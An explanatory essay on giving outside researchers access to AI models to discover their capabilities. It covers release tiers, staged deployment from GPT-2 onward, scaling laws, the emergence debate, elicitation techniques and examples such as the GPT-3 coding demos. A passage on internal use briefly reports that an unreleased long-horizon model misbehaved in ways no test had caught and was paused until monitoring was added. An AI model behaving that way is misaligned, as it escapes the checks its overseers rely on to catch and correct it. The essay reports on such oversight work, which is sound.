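# Giving outside researchers access to advanced AI models to find out what the models can do

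## Who gets access to a model, and what developers hope to learn

Companies and laboratories that develop large AI models often let some outsiders use them before the general public can. Mathematicians, physicians, biologists and security specialists get accounts, try the model on their own work and tell the developer what they found. Developers give several reasons for this, including that they do not fully know what their models can do, even though they chose the training data, paid for the computing and ran the tests.

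The usual reason given for outside access is that people can ask a general-purpose model about tax law, enzyme kinetics or Portuguese verse, and no company employs enough specialists to judge all the replies. Irene Solaiman wrote in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that developers probably understand their own systems best, but that working out a system's wider effects takes expertise from many disciplines, which one organisation rarely has. OpenAI acknowledged more bluntly in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "we cannot predict all of the beneficial ways people will use our technology".

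Solaiman was writing about impact and OpenAI about uses, neither of which is quite the same as capability. People can find a new use for an ability that the developer knew about. A teacher might turn a chatbot into a quiz generator, for example, but the developer would already have known that the model could write questions.

A *capability* is something a model can do reliably enough to matter, under at least one practical way of using it. Translating Polish rental contracts is a capability if the model does it well enough for tenants to act on the results, but not if it manages only one contract in twenty. The definition requires only one practical way because a model may fail when asked plainly and succeed when asked with more care. *Elicitation* covers the prompts, tools, computing time and further training used to bring out what a model can do. For example, a chatbot that adds up a household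 budget wrongly may get the total right when its user lets it work in a spreadsheet. A *harness* is software around a model that splits up a task, calls the model many times and checks its work, such as a program that feeds a year of receipts to the model one by one and sends back any whose items do not add up to the total.

Elicitation, or how a researcher draws out a model's abilities, matters a good deal in research. OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025) acknowledges that the model can be sensitive to scaffolding (roughly, the software around the model and the structure of the prompts) and to warm-up problems (easier exercises given before the hard one). Two people can therefore ask the same model the same question and form different views of what it can do.

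A *domain expert* is someone with working knowledge of a field, such as a hospital pharmacist who would notice that a suggested dose is wrong for a patient with failing kidneys. Developers can hire domain experts, so the usefulness of their expertise is not enough to justify giving outsiders access.

### The forms of access

Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ranked the ways of releasing a system from least to most open: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. She mainly argued that each step towards openness makes outside research and auditing easier but risks harder to control. Sorting the options by who gets access, from the fewest people to the most, gives a slightly different list that better suits the question of who might discover something.

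With **internal use only**, the developer's staff can do nearly anything with the model, including training it further and examining its inner workings. The developer can record every session and shut the model off at will. In 2026, OpenAI paused access to an unreleased model built to work alone for long periods after it misbehaved in ways that no existing test had caught. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a few employees had been using the model, and how the company restored access after adding monitoring. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research in sealed-off test environments and release to customers. Outsiders learn what the company chooses to publish, and may not learn that the model exists. Solaiman warned that such announcements can be cherry-picked, giving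 the example of sample pictures that showed only animals and human silhouettes.

**Early access** means that invited people use a model before its public release, usually under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI summarised the terms of one such agreement in its report on the language model GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Partners could use the model only for approved research and could not pass it on. They had to send OpenAI an update every four weeks and a final written report on any key scientific discoveries. They also had to submit manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds. Some partners received the model itself and others a secure interface to it. A developer can log how partners use an interface, but it learns how they use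 their own copy mainly from their reports. It can also close an interface quickly, whereas it must rely on a contract to get a copy back.

Either side could end the GPT-2 agreement with 30 days' notice. This lends some support to a concern raised in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) that testers may think they will lose access if they share unflattering results. The paper proposes that a neutral board decide who gets access. It says such a board would also help reveal a wider range of uses, though a staged release might still miss some.

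Under **trusted access**, vetted people or organisations use a model, or a less restricted version of one, that is not available to the public. They mostly use it to do their own work, and the developer need not release it publicly afterwards. Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview model this way in April 2026 because of the model's skill in cybersecurity. In *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, Tanabe (2026) expected access to split into a general tier and a restricted one. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can log what users do and revoke their accounts. But Solaiman noted that approved users can share a screen or a password with people who were not vetted, without the developer knowing.

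**Public release** opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays, through an app or an API (a programming interface that lets other software call the model). App users can mostly just type and read, while API users can build harnesses, run thousands of trials and sometimes train the model further. API users can also work out facts that the developer has withheld. Solaiman recounts that researchers used testing software from the collective EleutherAI to infer the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API. The developer can monitor and limit traffic, ban users and retire the model. But traffic is a poor guide to whether an answer was any good. If a chemist tries a reaction that the model suggested, for example, the developer learns whether it worked only if the chemist reports it.

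With **open weights**, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run the model. Users can also modify it and remove its safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties of open weights, including that the developer cannot monitor how the model is used and cannot take it back. Open weights give outside researchers the most freedom to elicit a model's capabilities. But the best open models trail the best closed ones, by six months to a year according to an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that the paper cites, so researchers who depend on open weights cannot study the most advanced models.

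A developer can move a model from one of these forms of access to the next, but does not always control when that happens. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

The best-known early attempt to release a language model in steps began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The model could write several coherent paragraphs, and the company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. OpenAI immediately published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and followed with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. It spaced out the releases so that it could study each size before releasing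 a larger one, and so that others had time to adapt.

Four institutions became OpenAI's research partners on GPT-2. Cornell University studied how readily people fall for machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might exploit the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether statistical methods could detect the model's output. None of the four had the job of finding out what GPT-2 was good for. That information came from people who had started using the model on their own. In their report, Solaiman and colleagues listed poetry, games, grammar correction, a prototype that answered medical questions, and Deep TabNine, a tool that completes lines of computer code. The maker of Deep TabNine had trained GPT-2 further on about two million code files, so this was elicitation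 in the full sense. The report disclosed that he was a former OpenAI intern, so he was not entirely an outsider.

OpenAI found little evidence of misuse. By November outsiders had replicated GPT-2, and one group had published its version, so there was less to gain by holding back the largest model.

The approach later became a policy called *iterative deployment*, which means releasing successive models in steps and learning from how people use each one. OpenAI explained the reasoning most fully in its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company argued that if AI improves gradually, the way to make the next system safe and useful is to learn from the current one. It added that assessments before and after deployment give it a better understanding of "both capabilities and hazards". It now described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when it expected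 progress to come in one sudden jump.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected to that history. As Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Brundage held that the GPT-2 release had been iterative deployment all along, with lessons shared at each step. The record from 2019 seems to support him. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made a point that is more awkward for the policy. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. He was talking about safety, but the point also applies to capability, because what users found in the last model is a good guide to the next one only if the two are much alike.

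Others rejected the premise, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI complained that OpenAI was treating uncertainty as a reason to press ahead, when the possibility that superintelligence might kill everyone was a reason to wait.

By July 2026 OpenAI had stretched the idea of iterative deployment to include use by its own employees. It wrote that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and again credited iterative deployment with revealing what its tests had missed. Evidence that a developer learns from its employees' use of a model is not automatically evidence that it learns from giving outsiders access.

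At the end of 2026, developers typically release a leading model to the public in stages, if they release it at all. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to selected cybersecurity and business customers, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Paying subscribers and API users were due to follow within about a week, Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Later that month, OpenAI halted the rollout of a more advanced model over safety concerns, according to AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026).

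### Discovery, danger checks and publicity

Developers give outsiders access for at least three purposes, though their announcements often don't distinguish between them. One is to discover what the model can do. This requires a wide range of people working on real problems of their own, because nobody can specify in advance what they are looking for. OpenAI described its work with scientists as a way to learn "where the models are useful, where they fail". Failures are as informative as successes for this purpose, provided that someone records them.

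Developers check a model for danger by working through a list of harmful abilities, setting a threshold for each and testing whether the model crosses it. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This finding covers only the capability the testers set out to measure, so a hospital could not learn from it how well Astra reads X-rays. Other safety work is even further from discovering what a model can do. In November 2026 OpenAI gave four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access on its own premises, but according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, their task was to evaluate the model's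 alignment, the safeguards and the monitoring, not to find out what a chemist could do with the model.

Another motive for giving access is publicity. While OpenAI was withholding the full GPT-2 in 2019, it let a few news outlets try a demonstration version, and Nolan recalls that some critics wondered whether the whole affair was a stunt to advertise the model's power. A commercial motive doesn't change whether a result is correct, such as a proof that a mathematician found with a model's help, but it can affect which results the public hears about. OpenAI said that its GPT-5 case studies were "curated illustrations" and not a systematic sample. Such a collection can show that something happened at least once, but not how often the model fails.

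Developers claim that outsiders, especially domain experts, find capabilities that the company's own staff and tests would have missed or found much later. Sometimes they go further and say they learn what a model can do in medicine, mathematics or biology only after people in those fields have used it. One clear case of a developer finding such a capability by itself would disprove this stronger claim, but the weaker one could still be true despite many such cases.

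The claim that outsiders can find capabilities a developer misses would be stronger if an outsider got a model to do something the developer had not noticed or had judged out of reach, if other people could repeat the result, and if it depended on knowledge or a way of working that the company lacked. The claim would be weaker if the staff already knew, if the expert had done the hard part, or if a plain prompt that any employee could have typed gave the same result. It would be much weaker if employees with unreleased models kept finding the capabilities first. The best test would give insiders and outsiders the same model at the same time and compare what each group found. Without that comparison, a capability discovered after release is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody can check what the staff would have found with another six months.

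## Why a developer cannot foresee everything its model can do

Engineers make a language model by designing a network and a training procedure, running the procedure on an enormous amount of text, and then testing the result to find out what it can do. They don't write code for each ability, such as translating a rental contract, the way a spreadsheet company writes code for each function, so they can't list the model's abilities in advance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, once called predicting them "a fun guessing game". Barnett and Thiergart (2024) quote that remark in *Declare and Justify* and add that developers sometimes don't know what a system can do even after testing it. Both work at MIRI, and they want regulators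 to halt development when a company cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests.

Anyone arguing for outside access has to explain why more testing by the developer's own staff would still leave gaps. It isn't enough that the developer doesn't know everything its model can do before testing it, because the developer could just test more.

### Smooth loss and uneven tasks

A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its *loss* on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and one quarter gives about 1.39. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss.

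Researchers can forecast this average fairly well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the usual formula, which in simpler letters is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the other five values from smaller models and use them to forecast the loss of a large one. More parameters shrink the first fraction and more data shrink the second, so the loss falls towards a floor, E. Getting good estimates takes patience. When Lourie and colleagues tried only four training configurations at each model size, they could not see the pattern at all, and they needed 256 to get an accurate law.

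A developer can forecast a model's average loss well and still know little about how the model will do on a particular task. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, all then at Anthropic, explained in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that one task is a tiny part of everything a model might write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss hardly moves. They compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Suppose the digits in the answers to three-digit sums make up one token in a million. A model that goes from guessing those digits to always getting them right lowers its average loss by about two millionths, too little to see on a chart. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit sums right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version got 8% right, and the 175-billion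 version 80%.

Loss became a public topic again in November 2026, when OpenAI published figures for its models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a shared measure of progress, arguing that most other techniques harness intelligence that comes from this one simple process. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI could chart the fall in loss, but the mathematical results could not be inferred from the figure 0.76. The company also expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but a chemist could not tell from that phrase whether to expect help with chemistry.

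The steps between models are also getting larger. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. According to Robert Trager, learning from successive releases requires the changes between them to stay small, which is harder at that pace.

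### Are the sudden jumps real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from smaller models. Addition in GPT-3 became a standard example, and the paper lists dozens of cases. In one, GPT-3's developers found that even their largest version did no better than guessing on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences. They thought the architecture or training objective might be the cause, and suggested building a model that reads in both directions. Google later got above-chance results with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, without making that change, so the people who knew GPT-3 best had probably misjudged why it failed.

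In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most sudden jumps in models' abilities come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of correct answers goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, which looks like a sudden jump. But the average number of wrong digits falls steadily, from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

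Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit, the jump disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, the small models did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice. They also deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable score.

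Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they noted that the improvement in loss didn't let them predict how large a model had to be before its score rose.

The mirage explanation has other problems. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that partial credit can reward answers that are far off. A model that adds 4237 and 5487 and gets 2724 instead of 9724 is off by 7,000, but it earns most of the credit because only one digit is wrong. They also review experiments in which the jumps remained after the scoring changed. In one, Du and co-authors trained models of three sizes and found that performance on certain tests stayed near chance until the loss fell below a threshold, then rose sharply, even with partial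 credit. But Sun and Wang, whose work Berti and colleagues also describe, examined thousands of openly available models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The performance curves wavered, and on three of the harder tests the largest models did worse.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offered an explanation that accommodates both camps. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random seed (the starting number that fixes a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data). At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned to add numbers longer than any in training and those that had not. The likelihood of learning this skill rose gradually with model size, but any single model either had it or lacked it. The two groups remained when they replaced accuracy with a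 continuous measure based on loss.

This matters because a developer usually trains a flagship model only once. Even if it knew the odds of a training run producing a skill, it would have to test the finished model to learn whether that model has it. I would not rely too heavily on this argument for the largest systems, though.

Zhao and colleagues could do so many runs only because the models were small. In a related test on multiple-choice questions, a model three times the size succeeded with every seed.

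For the question of access, the definition of a capability settles part of this dispute. A bookkeeper needs the whole sum to be right, so strict scoring matters to her, and a model that improves steadily on single digits can still become useful to her quite suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that developers can see such a change coming by tracking partial credit, but developers can do that only for tasks that somebody has already turned into a test.

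A developer in 2026 can foresee a good deal about how its model will perform on the tasks on its list, but it has no such forecast for a task that nobody there has thought of. Even known tasks can be hard to forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that only 18 of them (39%) improved predictably as loss fell. Small changes in the set-up, such as the number of answer choices, could change the trend. Newer methods do better. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to extend a model's record of results, and its forecasts of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by about two percentage points on average. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that researchers can also anticipate some jumps in performance by training smaller models further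 on the task.

### Abilities that need drawing out

Elicitation makes forecasting harder still, because a technique that does nothing for a small model may work on a large one. Wei and colleagues give the example of *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In their survey, this beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow written instructions harmed the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones. Another group soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design. A developer that tried either technique on a cheap small model might have dropped it and missed what it could do for a large one.

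A model can also score low because it fails to answer in the required format. In the multiple-choice test by Zhao and colleagues, some models scored near 0% for this reason, though guessing would have earned 25%. Their scores were therefore almost no evidence of what they knew.

A model's loss is little help in foreseeing what the model can do. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a finding that models with the same loss and the same training data have the same capabilities, even when nobody can tell in advance what those are. A developer could therefore know that two models are equally able without knowing what either can do. The loss figures also describe a model before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that they do not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write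 code, among other things. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and co-wrote the 2022 paper on predictability and surprise.

The gains from those later stages seem to be large. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated in November 2026 that among open-weight reasoning models with the same underlying loss, scores on a general capability index still rose about half as fast as for the best open-weight models overall. The uncertainty is wide, from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Barnett and Thiergart cite a 2023 paper by Tom Davidson and three co-authors that reached the conclusion in its title, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*.

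One reliable success shows that a model has a capability, but a failure shows only that the methods tried so far did not work. Testers cannot use a method they don't know about, so Barnett and Thiergart treat adequate elicitation as an assumption that developers have to justify.

But a developer's staff have the advantage in elicitation, because they have freer access to the model and can spend far more computing time on a problem than a customer would pay for. If finding hidden abilities took only effort and equipment, the developer would usually find them first, so outsiders have to contribute something else.

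### What a specialist notices

Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked which of them would reoffend. Nobody had built the models for this, and the researchers thought nobody should use them for it. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm. When the descriptions included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

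Anthropic's own staff found this ability, so such discoveries do not always require outsiders. But the staff used data from the news organisation ProPublica and a prompt that other researchers had written for human volunteers. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that many more such skills probably remained undiscovered. They wanted academics to have better means of studying large models, partly because academics "can draw on more varied expertise than the private sector".

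Judging a model's answers takes expertise, as does knowing what to ask. Suppose a model proposes a way to keep a vaccine stable without a refrigerator. An engineer at the company might mistake a method that has been in textbooks for thirty years for a new one, or might overlook a new method because it reads like the others. A chemist who works on vaccines would recognise the old method and know which experiment could show whether the new one works. She would also know whether a benchmark on vaccine storage resembles the real job. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that, in tests for dangerous abilities, choosing a good stand-in for the real task is likely to take significant knowledge of the field.

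Experts can also overlook what a model can do. A chemist who saw last year's model fail at a problem may not try it on this year's model, while a newcomer may try it because they don't know it is hard.

### One niche in ten thousand

Suppose a new model has a capability that nobody has noticed and that shows up in only one of 10,000 niches, such as the restoration of old organ pipes. If the developer invites fifty testers, each from a different niche, the chance that one of them restores organ pipes is 50 in 10,000. Even if the testers never miss anything, the developer has only a 0.5% chance of hearing about the capability from them.

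Now suppose the developer releases the model to 100,000 people, spread evenly across the niches. About ten of them restore organ pipes. Most will never find the capability, will not realise that it is unusual, or will not bother to tell anyone, so assume each has a 1% chance of recognising and reporting it. The chance that none of them reports it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the chance of at least one report is a little under 10%.

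The developer is about 19 times more likely to learn of the capability from public release than from the fifty testers, but public release still fails to reveal it nine times out of ten. Each tester is worth about a hundred users, because testers in the example always notice and report. The reporting rate matters as much as the number of users. If each of the ten restorers had a 10% chance of recognising and reporting the capability, the developer's chance of hearing about it would rise to 65% with no additional users.

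The assumption of an even spread favors public release, because organ restorers may be less keen on chatbots than programmers are. If only one restorer signs up, the chance of a public report falls to 1%. But a real model may have many unnoticed capabilities. If it had 200, each in a different niche, the fifty testers would find one on average, and the public would report about 19.

Some users will also be wrong. If one user in 1,000 reports a capability that the model does not have, the developer receives about 100 false reports. When there is only one real capability to find, the developer can expect an average of 0.1 true reports, so almost every report it receives will be false. With 200 real capabilities, about one report in six is true. If the developer waited for a second person to report the same thing, it would almost always miss a real capability, because the chance that two or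 more of the ten restorers write in is only about 0.4%. A developer that relies on the public to find capabilities therefore still needs experts to check each claim, such as someone who knows organ pipes for a claim about organ pipes.

### Could the developer just hire the experts?

Hiring testers seems affordable. About 960 testers, each from a different niche, would match the 100,000 users if they missed nothing. At $1,000 each for a day's work, they would cost a little under $1 million, while Ganguli and colleagues cite an estimate of several million dollars for training GPT-3 alone. Hiring one tester from each of the 10,000 niches would cost $10 million. Developers already pay specialists to write and mark test questions, and some employ mathematicians.

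A developer cannot hire an expert to test its model in every niche, because nobody has a complete list of niches. Someone at the company has to think of organ pipes before it can hire an organ restorer, and the capabilities it is most likely to miss are in areas where it would not think to look. Hired testers also tend to work to a brief and a deadline, while a user with a stubborn problem brings her own files and may return to it for months. Users also try things for which no manager would approve a budget, such as jokes, hobbies, bad ideas and combinations of unrelated subjects.

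This reply is weaker if the developer hires people on different terms. It could pay a thousand specialists to spend a month on whatever they liked, and ask each to recommend someone in a field the company had never heard of. This would give it much of the variety without a public release. Hiring on those terms closely resembles early access, which suggests that the benefit comes from many different people working on their own problems, whoever pays them.

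A developer could also have its model write and attempt problems in every field the developer can name, which would be cheaper still. That should work well where a program can check the answers. In a subject like organ pipes, where a program can't, the model would be marking its own work, and it may repeat in its marking any mistakes it made in answering.

The argument for outside researchers is weakest in fields the developer already watches closely. Its employees write software all day with the company's newest models, and the figures OpenAI published in November 2026 measure loss on the company's own code. Mathematics is similar wherever a computer can check a proof. Developers also test for skill in cyberattacks before release, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of a skill it already knew about. Staff in these fields get the model months before anyone else. They can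 still misjudge it, as GPT-3's creators did with Word in Context. But an outsider would probably need a new method, like the academic teams whose harnesses got more out of a model than a direct question did.

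## Capabilities that users found after public release

The best-known example of users discovering what a model could do comes from 2020 and involves programming, which AI developers now watch more closely than almost any other field. People who had just got access to OpenAI's GPT-3 posted web pages and small apps that it had written. OpenAI's leaders said they had not expected this, and a year later the company was offering Codex, a model trained for programming. This account is mostly true, but the dates suggest that OpenAI knew more in advance than people usually say.

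### The GPT-3 beta

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a research paper in May 2020 and opened it to outsiders in a private beta on 11 June. Users typed some text and the model continued it, so they could use the same interface for any task they could put into words. In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) invited people to build products with the model or to "help us explore the strengths and limits of this technology". OpenAI chose whom to admit, so this was early access and not yet public release. But the users it admitted included hobbyists and small firms with their own projects, and they posted their results publicly.

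Invitations went out slowly, but by mid-July users had posted many demonstrations on social media, and MIT Technology Review described several in *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*. In one, an app by the web developer Sharif Shameem, a user could ask for "a button that looks like a watermelon", or for large red text and a blue button marked Subscribe. GPT-3 turned the description into code for a web page, which the app displayed. On 17 July, 36 days after the beta opened, Shameem tweeted that he had built a working app just by describing it. A programmer who shared the tweet in *If any of you are on Twitter and following the tech trends* found it amazing and unsettling. Someone with eight years in the job replied that they had seen plenty of tools that were supposed to make them obsolete.

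Anyone could check one of Shameem's pages by looking at it, for example to see whether the button resembled a watermelon. Other people soon got similar results. Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, a newsletter round-up from one month into the beta, lists Harley Turan and Sonny Lazuardi, who both had GPT-3 write components for web pages. Nobody seems to have counted how many descriptions GPT-3 got wrong.

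Some other demonstrations in the round-up were harder to judge. Francis Jervis had GPT-3 turn plain English into legal English, and gave it a complaint that mould in an apartment had made the tenant sick. The model added that the mould was toxic and allergenic and that the tenant could no longer work or enjoy the usual pastimes, none of which the complaint had mentioned. A lawyer would notice that the model had made up facts for a court filing, but other readers may notice only that the style is right.

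### What OpenAI already knew

During an online demonstration of Codex in August 2021, Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the GPT-3 applications that most captured people's imaginations had been the programming ones. The company found this funny "because we didn't make the model to be good at coding at all", he said, as quoted in TechTalks' *What to expect from OpenAI’s Codex API*. The New York Times' *A.I. Can Now Write Its Own Computer Code* (2021) reported that GPT-3's short, simple programs had surprised even the researchers who built it. While the GPT-3 beta was still new, the games programmer John Carmack had called the discovery that it could write code "almost accidental".

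OpenAI had a model that could write code before the beta opened. Sam Altman demonstrated it in May 2020 at Build, Microsoft's conference for developers. OpenAI had trained the model further on code from GitHub, where programmers store and share their work, and it wrote lines of Python automatically, as WIRED recalled a year later. The blogger dmm discussed the demonstration in *OpenAI code generation breakthrough* (2020) on 22 May, 20 days before the beta. Datamation's *Microsoft Moves Toward AI That Creates Offspring* reports that Altman spoke of a large language model doing things that nobody had initially expected, such as writing code from a description.

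The paper that introduced Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), supports the same conclusion. It reports that OpenAI collected the training code in May 2020, from 54 million public projects on GitHub. It also says that OpenAI's own "early investigation of GPT-3" revealed that the model could write simple programs, which excited the researchers because nobody had explicitly trained it to. OpenAI's staff were therefore probably surprised by the results of their own tests, before any beta user had logged in.

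Brockman's remark is consistent with this if he meant that OpenAI had not expected users to like programming best, which would be a discovery about demand. Users may also have discovered a narrower ability: GPT-3 could lay out a web page from a plain description without any special training on code. The essayist Gwern, in *GPT-3*, credits Shameem with discovering it. Murati, then a senior vice president at OpenAI, likewise wrote in *Language & Coding Creativity* (2022) that outside developers had demonstrated it. Neither account rules out that someone at the company had tried the same thing in April.

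Codex first reached the public in the summer of 2021 through GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. About a month later, OpenAI invited businesses and developers to build on Codex through the API. To measure how good it was, Chen and colleagues wrote 164 small programming problems by hand, because the model's training data from GitHub already included solutions to many published ones. Each problem described a function in words and came with an average of 7.7 tests that ran the model's code and checked what it returned. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none.

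A score of zero seems hard to reconcile with the demonstrations of 2020. The difference is partly because a web page still works if a button is slightly out of place, whereas a function that fails one of its tests counts as wrong. The comparison also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because the version in the paper's main chart had 12 billion parameters and the full model had 175 billion. Even so, GPT-3 probably could not write Python functions reliably enough to be useful, at least when given a plain request. It is more likely that it could sketch a simple web page.

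Codex's programming ability came mostly from the code it was trained on, rather than from a talent already hidden in GPT-3. Chen and colleagues had expected that starting from GPT-3 would help, because it already had a good grasp of English. To their surprise, it made training faster but did not improve the finished model's performance. They suggested that the collection of code, 159 gigabytes after filtering, might be so large that the head start no longer mattered. The demonstrations of 2020 had shown that the skill was worth training for, and Brockman said the company knew it could "make something happen" if it put in some effort.

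### Getting the model to work in steps

Players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which a language model told the story, may have found a capability that OpenAI had missed. The game's "Dragon" version ran on GPT-3. OpenAI's paper had reported that GPT-3 failed at most multiplication. According to Gwern, players and early API users found in July 2020 that they could get right answers from it by inventing a conversation in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

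The trick works because a language model produces its reply one token at a time and can use all the text so far. If asked for 17 × 24 outright, the model has to produce 408 without writing any intermediate steps. If a character first says that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68, the model only has to add those two numbers. The trick was later named chain-of-thought prompting. It can fail, because one wrong intermediate number usually makes the answer wrong.

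The developer had tested this skill, recorded a failure and published it. About two months later, outsiders using the same model showed that the failure was partly due to the prompt. Others could repeat the result, and Gwern notes that EleutherAI and several academic groups rediscovered it under names such as "scratchpad". In these ways it is a stronger example than web layouts.

The players weren't domain experts, and multiplication isn't a specialist subject. Any OpenAI employee could have typed the same prompts. The players' advantages were a lot of time and a game that already took the form of a conversation between characters. Persistence also helped. In the discussion of *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, an early post on the forum LessWrong about prompting GPT-3 in steps, one participant wrote that finding the right prompts had not been trivial and that they had almost quit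 several times. This is good evidence for giving many people access, but it hardly supports choosing specialists in particular.

Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the best-known academic paper on the technique came out 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, so for a year and a half a model that outsiders could use was much more capable than people had thought. Matuschak takes this as a sign that it may be impossible to evaluate models reliably before release. The players' discovery supports this point, but it also shows that somebody knew the technique for most of those 19 months. A hospital or a bank can't learn much about what a model can do from a trick that circulates among players of a fantasy game, and a developer may not hear of the trick or may not take it seriously.

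It is also unclear whether AI laboratories learned the technique from the players. Asking a model to show its working is a natural thing to try on a mathematics problem, and several groups seem to have thought of it independently. If so, the players were first, but developers would have found the technique fairly soon without AI Dungeon.

### Mathematicians with open problems

By 2025 developers were training their models to reason at length before answering, and mathematicians began to try them on unsolved problems. Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles, who works on optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best option under constraints, had been testing ChatGPT since 2023. At first he asked it to turn descriptions of scheduling problems, such as a baseball season, into equations, but it left out some of the constraints. In 2025 newer models solved the same class of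 problems reliably, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026). Because Ryu had returned to the same kind of problem, he could tell that the models had improved and that his questions had not simply become easier.

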